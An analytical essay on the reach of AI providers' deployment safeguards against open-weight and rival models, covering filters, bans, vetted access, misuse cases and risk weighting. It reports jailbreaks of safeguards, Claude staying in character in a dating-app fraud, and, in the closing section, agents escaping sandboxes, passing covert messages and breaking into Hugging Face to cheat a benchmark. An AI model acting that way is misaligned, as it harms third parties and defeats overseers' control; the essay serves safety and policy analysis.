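# How far AI providers' deployment safeguards reach when open-weight and separately developed models are available

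## What deployment safeguards are and who can enforce them

A deployment safeguard is a safety measure that an AI provider, a company that runs a model for others to use, applies to the model in use. These safeguards include usage rules, refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. Providers such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, use them to stop people from getting help with things like making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers.

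A common objection is that deployment safeguards achieve little, because someone ChatGPT refuses to help can download a different model or use one built by a rival company or a state, and governments negotiate their own terms anyway. Judging this objection requires knowing which uses of AI the safeguards affect, which depends mostly on who holds the model.

### Weights, hosted models and copies

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training, the expensive part of making a model, finds good values for them. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. This changes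 the weights and therefore what the model does.

Most users type into an app or use software that sends text to the provider over an API (a channel through which one program calls another). The model runs on machines that the provider owns or rents, and users receive only its answers, not the file containing its weights. This is a hosted model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes that file for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer cannot take it back, because people can go on copying it indefinitely. Open-weight models are less open than "open source" traditionally means, since, as Özcan and colleagues point out, many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code.

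A provider that keeps a model's weights private controls all access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a company with closed weights can put content filters around the model and enforce its usage policy at the points of access, whereas people can share and modify open weights without oversight. A developer that releases weights can attach licence terms to the download but has few means of enforcing them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

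A company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. That company can then filter requests and ban customers as it chooses, while the original developer has no say. Who can enforce safeguards on a particular request therefore depends on who owns and controls the machines that process it, even when the model is open-weight.

### One request through a hosted service

Someone who wants a hosted model's help with growing a virus first needs an account. Anthropic restricts its consumer product to adults and asks for proof of age when it detects signs of a younger user, according to *Age assurance on Claude*. For certain capabilities, the company has a stricter check. *Identity verification on Claude* lists a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, or, for an organisation, its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic describes this as a rollout for "a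 few use cases", so plenty of users will never have shown ID.

The user also accepts the provider's usage policy, which states what people may not do with the model. The policy doesn't block anything by itself, but it sets out what the later steps should catch and gives the provider grounds to ban a user.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an unusually full public account of the safeguards that apply once a user sends a prompt to one of the family's three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. A two-tier monitor checks every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier, a program that sorts text by topic, and it checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner determines where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

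Meanwhile, the model produces its own answer, which may be a refusal because OpenAI trained it to decline such requests. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately, so that the same trick is less likely to get past both. On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers also monitor the intermediate numbers the model computes as it generates text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate check, and either blocks the rest or lets it continue.

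None of these layers is perfect alone. Without the monitor, Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's refusal test. On a different, deliberately difficult test set, the monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Those percentages come from hard examples, so they do not measure the miss rate in everyday traffic.

According to OpenAI's help page, the user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, and then the answer either resumes or is replaced by the message "This content can't be shown". The user may be able to retry with Luna, which is faster and less capable and does not use this extra check. After several risky-looking requests, the check can also apply for a while to everything the account sends to Sol or Terra, including questions unrelated to biology or hacking.

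Safeguards can also change a model's response instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering," in which the company's software adds instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words.

The last safeguards apply after the model has answered. To look for patterns over weeks, a provider has to keep conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in June 2026 that users of Anthropic's Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. To find misuse that shows only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. OpenAI may send accounts that exceed a risk threshold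 to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a stricter blocking setting, an invitation to apply for vetted access (a programme that gives checked users a less restricted model), suspension or a ban.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in those months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The 11.4 million includes bans for breaching the consumer and commercial terms and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so it is not a count of dangerous people stopped. Because a banned person may try to open another account, Anthropic also works to block fraudulent sign-ups.

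Many requests reach the provider through apps built by other developers. The provider then sees the developer's account but may not see who is typing. OpenAI lets these developers attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so that it can act against one end user without cutting off the whole app. Anthropic advises developers to assign IDs to their users but lets them choose whether to pass those IDs on. Part of the enforcement on a hosted model therefore depends on app developers as well as the provider.

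### What travels with the weights

Of all these steps, only the trained refusal is in the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes the two as configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". Fable is open to the general public and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same arrangement for the November versions. Because the two products share the same weights, whatever separates them must be outside the weights, and a person who obtained the weights would not get Fable's extra blocks.

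Safety instructions in the system prompt also improved the 5.1 model's handling of harmful requests when Anthropic tested it on its own website. Someone running only the weights would have to supply those instructions themselves, and a person with bad intentions would leave them out.

| Step | Where it sits | What a downloaded copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Age and identity checks | Provider's sign-up system | Nothing |
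| Usage policy | Provider's terms | At most a licence text |
| Trained refusal | The weights | The refusal, until someone trains it away |
| System-prompt instructions | Text the provider inserts | Nothing, unless the new operator adds some |
| Filters and activation classifiers | Separate programs on the provider's machines | Nothing, unless the new operator installs some |
| Logging and review | Provider's storage and staff | No records that the developer can see |
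| Suspension or ban | Provider's account system | No account to close |

Developers sometimes publish filters alongside open weights. The UK AI Security Institute calls such safeguards trivial to disable, but still finds them useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. The section on published weights covers how long a model's trained refusal lasts when users try to remove it.

### Measures that are easily confused with safeguards

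Providers do several other things in the name of safety, and the objection about substitutes does not bear on them in the same way.

One safeguard is protecting the model's weights against theft. OpenAI lists this separately from its measures against misuse, and describes access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, and monitoring. For the later GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved versions of a model. These measures keep a hosted model on the provider's servers. A thief who got the weights would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model, and of the safeguards in the table, only the trained refusal would remain.

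Testing before release can show that a safeguard is missing, but it doesn't itself stop users from doing anything. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could increase the production and spread of spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

The model's trained character is harder to separate from deployment safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls a constitution, and the resulting character is in the weights, as a trained refusal is. The two also overlap in effect, since a model with decent values will decline to help a poisoner. They differ in purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to serious cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved.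 Character training matters for both but is the main defence against the second. The dispute over substitutes concerns the first, where somebody wants a harmful result and is choosing a tool.

### Reach, and two ways to fail

A safeguard's reach is the set of uses on which it operates. A safeguard can fail either because a use is outside its reach or because it operates on that use but doesn't work.

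A safeguard can be in place and still be defeated. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds before launch and, OpenAI reports, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing or framing requests that gets past the safeguards on many forbidden tasks without a redesign for each. The testers often needed only hours, though they had help that a real attacker lacks, including the exact policy wording and the safety reasoner's chain of thought. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search produced an attack that succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further fixes. Each time an attack succeeds, the provider's staff may notice it, fix the weakness and close the account.

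A safeguard can also be absent because the provider has no part in the use, which leaves the provider no later chance to intervene. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain for such requests sent to Astra, but even a 100% refusal rate would not affect a request that someone types into a different model on their own hardware. The claim that substitutes make safeguards pointless concerns this second failure, the absence of a safeguard, so evidence about jailbreaks does not settle it.

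A downloaded model whose refusals someone has trained away has lost one safeguard and never had the others. For the question of how far safeguards reach, it belongs with the cases where they are absent, because the developer cannot see or reverse the change.

### Three test cases

Three imagined users show how much the answer varies.

The first is a novice who asks a chat app how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Every layer described above applies. Anthropic judges that its 5.1 model, without the safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer than about persistent probing. It reasons that a novice would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals or a ban would slow them down considerably. The provider cannot control whether the novice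 then gives up or looks for another model.

The second is a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines to find weak points in the systems of hundreds of small firms. OpenAI says it designs its safeguards partly against people like this, "moderately skilled, low-resourced individuals and small groups" who attack poorly defended targets in bulk. But this group has no account with OpenAI. Nobody outside the group filters or logs its prompts, and the model's developer may never learn that the group exists. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the group can try to weaken.

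The third is a defence ministry that uses a model on a classified network with no connection to the public internet. The provider may have supplied the model willingly, under contract. The model keeps its trained refusals unless the ministry has asked for a version with fewer of them, and it may also come with filters if the contract provides for them. But the provider's staff may be unable to read the logs, and they can't impose an ordinary account ban. If the provider learns of a use it objects to, it can only enforce the contract or end it. The ministry can switch to another company or commission its own model.

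## Which uses of AI have the largest consequences

Which of the three hypothetical users above matters most depends on how one measures consequences. The novice with a virus could kill the most people, the criminal group is probably the most likely to succeed, and the defence ministry may be acting within the law.

### Measuring consequence

A use of AI is consequential if the harm it could cause is severe for each person affected, reaches many people, or is hard to undo. Encrypting a hospital's records is easier to undo than releasing a virus, because the hospital can restore the records from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading.

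None of these is a measure of how much the AI model contributed. If someone uses AI to build a bomb they could have built from a library book, the use is consequential, but the model has added little. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could do by other available means. A safeguard on the model can prevent at most that much harm.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt an attack, how often an attempt succeeds, and how severe a success is. AI can greatly increase the expected harm through the first two factors, even if successful attacks become no more severe. As an invented example, suppose 20 groups a year try to release a pathogen, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is 20 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. If AI doubles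 the success rate, the toll rises to 2,000, so AI's marginal risk is 1,000 deaths a year. If the higher success rate also leads another 20 groups to try, the toll rises to 4,000 and the marginal risk to 3,000.

Laws and forecasts also need a cut-off. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, gave one in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). He counts a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. He and his colleagues took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A cut-off like this works for attacks but misses harm that builds up through many small incidents, because no single incident is large enough to count.

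### Different weightings give different lists

Ranked by the worst single event they could cause, mass-casualty weapons come first, followed by cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The paper argues that a similar group could do far more damage with AI guidance on designing a pathogen, finding materials and dispersing it, because an engineered pathogen could exceed historical pandemics in scale and lethality.

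The US government's testing agreements follow this list. According to CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with the major companies to test models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements don't cover requests for help with an ordinary bombing. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as similarly important. The multiplication above supports this to some extent, because although a bombing kills fewer people than an epidemic, many more people attempt and carry out bombings.

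Military targeting and state surveillance have the largest consequences if the main worry is what governments do to people. The user is often an official institution with money, staff and legal authority, and the harm can continue for years. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, covered in the section on government and military use, was about such uses.

Automated AI research ranks near the top if irreversibility is given the most weight, because AI that builds better AI might produce systems that people can't control. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* ranks the danger of an AI takeover above the danger of people misusing models to make weapons. *Open Questions On Open Weights* bases a similar ordering on whether the first warning would come too late. It argues that waiting for a warning from a superintelligent AI would be foolish, because the AI would hide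 its intentions until it was ready. Criminals who hack people with open-weight models will cause visible damage early on, and governments can respond then. That test helps decide when to act, but a harm that gives plenty of warning can still be very large.

A final measure of consequence is the number of people affected. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for everyday tasks such as getting advice, doing homework and drafting emails, and a slight change in how an assistant answers reaches all of its users at once. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that the UK government's risk register already classes AI as a chronic risk, a category for slow-building problems rather than sudden emergencies. Mike Linksvayer, a policy executive at the code-hosting company GitHub, told a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Risks of Open Source AI Also Exist in Closed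 Systems* that closed AI is in some ways the bigger risk "simply because of the massive distribution".

### One rare catastrophe against a slight daily influence

Suppose AI help creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Now suppose a billion people ask assistants about their health, and the assistants are a little too reassuring. If one user in 100,000 puts off seeing a doctor each year and dies as a result, the toll is also 10,000 deaths a year.

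The two expected tolls are equal only because of the numbers chosen, and nobody knows the real numbers to within a factor of ten. The assumed size of the catastrophe matters most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked experts, skilled forecasters and the public how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, which is over 800 million people. At the same one-in-1,000 annual chance, a catastrophe of that size has an expected toll of at least 800,000 deaths a year. To match it, the overly reassuring assistants would have to cause the death of one user in 1,250 every year, which is far more than a slight influence.

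Expected deaths also don't reflect whether a harm can be corrected. A company can fix its assistant in the next update, but it can't stop an epidemic that way, which is a reason to give the catastrophe extra weight. The company first has to notice the problem, though, and an extra 10,000 deaths would be very hard to see among the roughly eight million that occur each year in a population of a billion. The net effect of assistants' daily influence might instead be to save lives, since they also persuade some people to see a doctor who otherwise wouldn't have.

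I don't think any formula settles this comparison, but the two harms differ in a way that matters for safeguards. The person planning an epidemic will consider other tools if one refuses. The person with a worrying lump will probably take the advice of whichever assistant they already use, so substitutes do little to weaken the provider's influence over them. Their protection depends mostly on how the provider trained the model to give advice, since their request contains nothing for a filter to block.

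A fraud that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026 shows how harm can be spread across conversations that look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised its service as fully human. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones and produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary roleplay app. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but it stayed in character. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but checking any single message would not have revealed the scheme.

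### Are the largest stakes outside consumer assistants?

One objection to safeguards is that the most dangerous uses of AI happen on classified networks, inside AI companies, or on models that people run themselves. If so, a chat app's refusal to discuss pathogens would not prevent those uses.

Some of the most consequential uses of AI happen outside consumer assistants. Automated AI research happens largely inside the companies that build the models, and the next section covers those internal uses. A ministry on a classified network is also not using a consumer app. But uses outside consumer assistants can still run on hosted models. The companies that run the best-known chat apps also sell the same models to programmers and businesses, and people with serious military and intelligence aims have been using them.

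Anthropic reports on misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, giving several copies of Claude different jobs. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Another user, whom Anthropic assesses to be a Chinese defence researcher, built software that ranks which radars, missile sites and command posts to suppress first. While building it, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

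Anthropic says that the Chinese technology company Alibaba used Claude in its AI research, to help develop training environments for its own models and to study new model designs. In another case, a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military loaded footage from hundreds of cameras into what they thought was Kimi, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to check whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests like this one to Anthropic's Claude.

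So every list above includes some uses that happen on hosted services, but how many is unknown. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It can also see misuse only of its own models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. The Chinese defence researcher was running a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Anthropic's cases are good evidence that dangerous work happens on hosted models, but they can't show what share of it does.

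### The biological research on Claude

The five biology cases in the same report involve the most severe kind of harm, and Anthropic explains how hard they were to judge. All of them involved working scientists who, the company says, got around its rules on which countries it serves.

| Research | Who was using Claude | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | A covert platform serving dozens of life scientists; the work was for a military research institute | Blocked the grant application |
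| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Blocked the work on stronger models, leaving two weak ones |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immune defences | A reseller's customer, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | Let it through |
| Designing molecules from animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Let most of it through |
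| Redesigning toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Let most of it through |

Anthropic could not determine whether any of these people meant harm, and does not claim they did. Research that makes a virus more dangerous can also help scientists develop vaccines or spot a natural outbreak early. The smallpox-related proposal involved removing a gene to weaken a virus, but knowing which gene does what would also help someone trying to strengthen one. The venom project had an explicit medical goal. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports, which looks worse but doesn't prove there was a weapons programme. Scientists may not even know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

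Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, went further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published details support "state-sponsored" in several cases, but supporting "weapons developers" would require intelligence that Anthropic has not made public. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked groups doing dual-use research (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) routinely evade its controls, not as a sign that an attack is imminent.

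In the chikungunya case, the automatic filter blocked the grant application in May 2026, and the combination of the topic and the military institute led Anthropic's staff to investigate further. They found a platform that hid its users' location, used a service that kept no record of their conversations, and sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the group's research write-ups.

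Account information mattered more in the other cases. The smallpox-related application came from a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and Anthropic traced the logins to machines shared with a network of accounts it had already banned. Anthropic built its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so the filter did not cover the venom and toxin work. The company banned those users for breaking its regional rules. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It would have had no activity to search if these laboratories had been running a model on their own computers.

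How much Claude helped varied a lot. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The newer Opus 5 drafted the entire smallpox-related application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it has no comparison group of scientists who did the same work without Claude.

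### What novices gained in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The comparison group of 76 had the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a real laboratory, with no instructions or teaching beyond safety and a short course on using AI. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

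The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through almost every intermediate step. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

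This result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. A very large benefit therefore looks unlikely, but the data are consistent with a moderate one.

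The trial also used old models. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5, all with their safety filters switched off. GPT-5 was available only in the last few weeks. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. It thinks the later 5.1 model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is consistent with the trial, since that model came out a year afterwards.

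The trial and the misuse cases involved different users and different models. Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models added little for beginners. Anthropic found trained scientists, some with state backing, using models up to Opus 5. A lack of hands-on skills held back the beginners, but these scientists already had those skills, so an assistant that is good at planning and writing might be worth more to them. I'd most like to see the results of a comparable trial with experts and 2026 models on this kind of work, which nobody has yet run.

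### What kind of model the first major attack might involve

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about such an event, including one about access to the model. It bases them on evidence about how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Casper, a co-author, told Pazzanese that a very large incident would probably involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

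That prediction is broad because it rules out little besides an attack that relies on a well-protected hosted model. An attack through either a badly protected chatbot or a downloaded model would confirm it, even though better safeguards might have stopped only the chatbot attack.

There is decent evidence that some hosted models are poorly protected against terrorists. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including plans for mass-casualty bombings in US cities and strikes on the electrical grid. CBS News reports in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* that three in five AI models failed a safety test by the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism.

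Producing a plan is still far from carrying out an attack, and neither result shows how much the models added to what a determined person could find elsewhere. Juelich's interviews are closer to real use. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told her in 2025 and 2026 that the group had begun using AI years earlier. Their accounts show that the group finds AI worth using, but not that AI makes mass-casualty attacks possible. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will exploit AI as it spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, much of the damage may come from many modest attacks, including some too small to count as major by Casper's definition.

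## Which uses of its own models a provider's safeguards cover

Even for its own models, a provider's safeguards cover some uses and not others. In July 2026, OpenAI applied the classifiers and account reviews described earlier to customers' use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but ran the same model without them in an internal hacking test. The test used agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. The agents, driven mainly by a second model that OpenAI never meant to release, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

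The safeguards on a request depend largely on the channel through which it reaches the model. Contract terms for cloud resale and government work differ between customers, so for those channels the table lists what a contract can change.

| Channel | What stays on | What the provider relaxes or lacks | Who can see the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Trained refusals, the provider's instructions, filters, account review | Very little | The provider |
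| Developer interface (API) | Trained refusals, filters, bans on the developer's account | The app's own instructions; often the end user's identity | The provider and the developer |
| Resale through a cloud company | Trained refusals; other layers if someone runs them | Possibly account checks, logs and bans | The cloud company; the provider if the contract allows |
| Customers whose data the provider does not keep | Trained refusals and filters that act at once | Review of past conversations | The provider's software, briefly |
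| Vetted access | Account, monitoring, withdrawal of access | Some blocks on biology or cybersecurity | The provider |
| Specialised government model | Whatever the contract includes | Possibly trained refusals, filters and ordinary bans | Sometimes only the customer |
| Internal research (OpenAI's hacking tests, July 2026) | Isolated computers, network security alerts | Classifiers, production instructions, automatic review, monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI's own staff |

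### Apps, developers and cloud companies

A provider has the most control over its consumer app, where it runs the servers, writes the system prompt, manages user accounts and stores conversations.

A developer who builds on the API gets the same trained model, usually behind the same filters, but writes their own system prompt and may also write their own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. Replacing the researchers' lightweight prompts with the system prompt and harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut the rate to less than 1% of its earlier level. This result is preliminary and comes from a single hacking benchmark, but it suggests that much of the protection against a model straying from its task can lie in text and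 software that a developer is free to replace.

OpenAI also recommends an "auto-review" mode in Codex. A second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions before the first model carries it out, and blocks the action or prompts the user. Because the mode is only recommended, some customers will presumably run Codex without it.

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company, such as Amazon or Google, instead of from its developer. If the cloud company runs the model on its own machines and manages the customers, it holds the accounts and the logs. It then must filter requests and ban customers itself or give the developer enough access to do so. Without that access, the developer can't connect a suspicious request to the same customer's earlier requests.

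Unofficial resale, as with the smallpox-related grant application, causes a similar problem. The provider sees one account, in which the worrying project is mixed with other people's ordinary work.

Some business customers arrange for the provider not to keep their prompts or the model's answers, as a hospital or law firm might want for confidentiality. A filter can still block individual requests, but the provider can't search past ones for patterns. Under such an arrangement, Anthropic would have found it much harder to detect the dating-app fraud or the research efforts linked to state institutions. Its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 reduces this problem for one of its strongest models, but is a drawback for customers with strict confidentiality rules.

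### Vetted access for security and biology work

Someone testing a bank's defences may ask for the same attack code as someone robbing it. Filtering on the request alone can't separate the two, so providers offer access to vetted users. Anthropic does this with Mythos. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber and, after the Hugging Face incident, encouraged security teams to apply (OpenAI, 2026).

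The provider can still monitor and close approved users' accounts. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of ways to release a model, Commey (2026) notes that controlled access can preserve monitoring and withdrawal, among other things. The drawbacks Commey lists include exposing prompts to the provider and shutting out users through price or eligibility rules. If an approved user is dishonest, or someone steals their login, the model will help with more than it would for a member of the public, but the provider has a verified identity to start from and can cut off access.

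Vetted access is also meant to give defenders a head start, which helps only if they use the model before attackers get a comparable one. Commey models this as a race between two random waiting times. Suppose defenders finish deploying their protection at a constant rate of μ per year, attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, and the developer has no date for a public release. The chance that the defenders finish first is then μ / (μ + λ).

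Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is λ = 0.95, an average wait of just over a year. Defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2) would finish first about 68% of the time. If slow vetting and installation raised their average to a year (μ = 1), they would finish first only about 51% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates, and the calculation assumes that the two waits are independent. But it shows why a programme that takes months to approve people can lose much of its value, even if it approves the right people.

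### Specialised models and stated exceptions

A provider can make an exception to its safeguards by removing a filter, as Anthropic does for Mythos. Training a different model is a larger exception because it changes the model's trained behavior, the only safeguard that stays with the weights when they are copied.

Anthropic says it wrote Claude's constitution for "mainline, general-access Claude models", which include the Claude in its app. It also has some models for specialised uses that "don't fully fit this constitution". Anthropic promises to keep evaluating how to make its models meet the core objectives, but in that passage it doesn't name the specialised models or explain how they differ from the rest. Readers therefore can't assume that all of the constitution applies to a version of Claude built for a particular customer.

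A government model can differ from a provider's other models in both its training and its filters. The section on government and military use covers what the contracts for such models allow.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI writes that research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards" it uses for external deployments. This exception covers training and testing, including tests of models that customers already have.

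### Safeguards inside the company

Safeguards can also cover some of a provider's internal uses and not others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before the incident the company monitored the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for a large majority of its internal coding agents' use. It also monitored many of its most advanced training runs. It did not run those monitors on the hacking tests.

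Staff run automated AI research on the provider's own machines, where age checks and account bans do little. A filter for biology or hacking wouldn't detect a risky experiment on a new model. Protection has to come from isolating the AI agents, monitoring what they do, and having people ready to stop a run.

OpenAI had good reason to switch off some safeguards when it ran ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. If a classifier had blocked the attempts, the test would have measured the classifier instead of the model's capabilities, which OpenAI needs to know to decide how much protection the public version requires. This justifies removing refusals and blocking filters, but not leaving out a monitor that only watches, which needn't affect the score.

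### How the agents got into Hugging Face

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in these tests had no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally. In May, during training, agents began leaving each other notes on that server. By 26 May, some had found a way to make it send requests to the internet for them. A team at OpenAI noticed both around that time.

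On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, the agents had internet access again and were leaving messages in folder names.

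Agents that were stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day an agent uploaded a data file designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose their secrets when they processed it. Other agents then found a way to run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrative access across several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

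The agents did this to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the secret string that counts as an answer, but they had read that the benchmark also checks how a model obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the days of hacking did not raise their scores.

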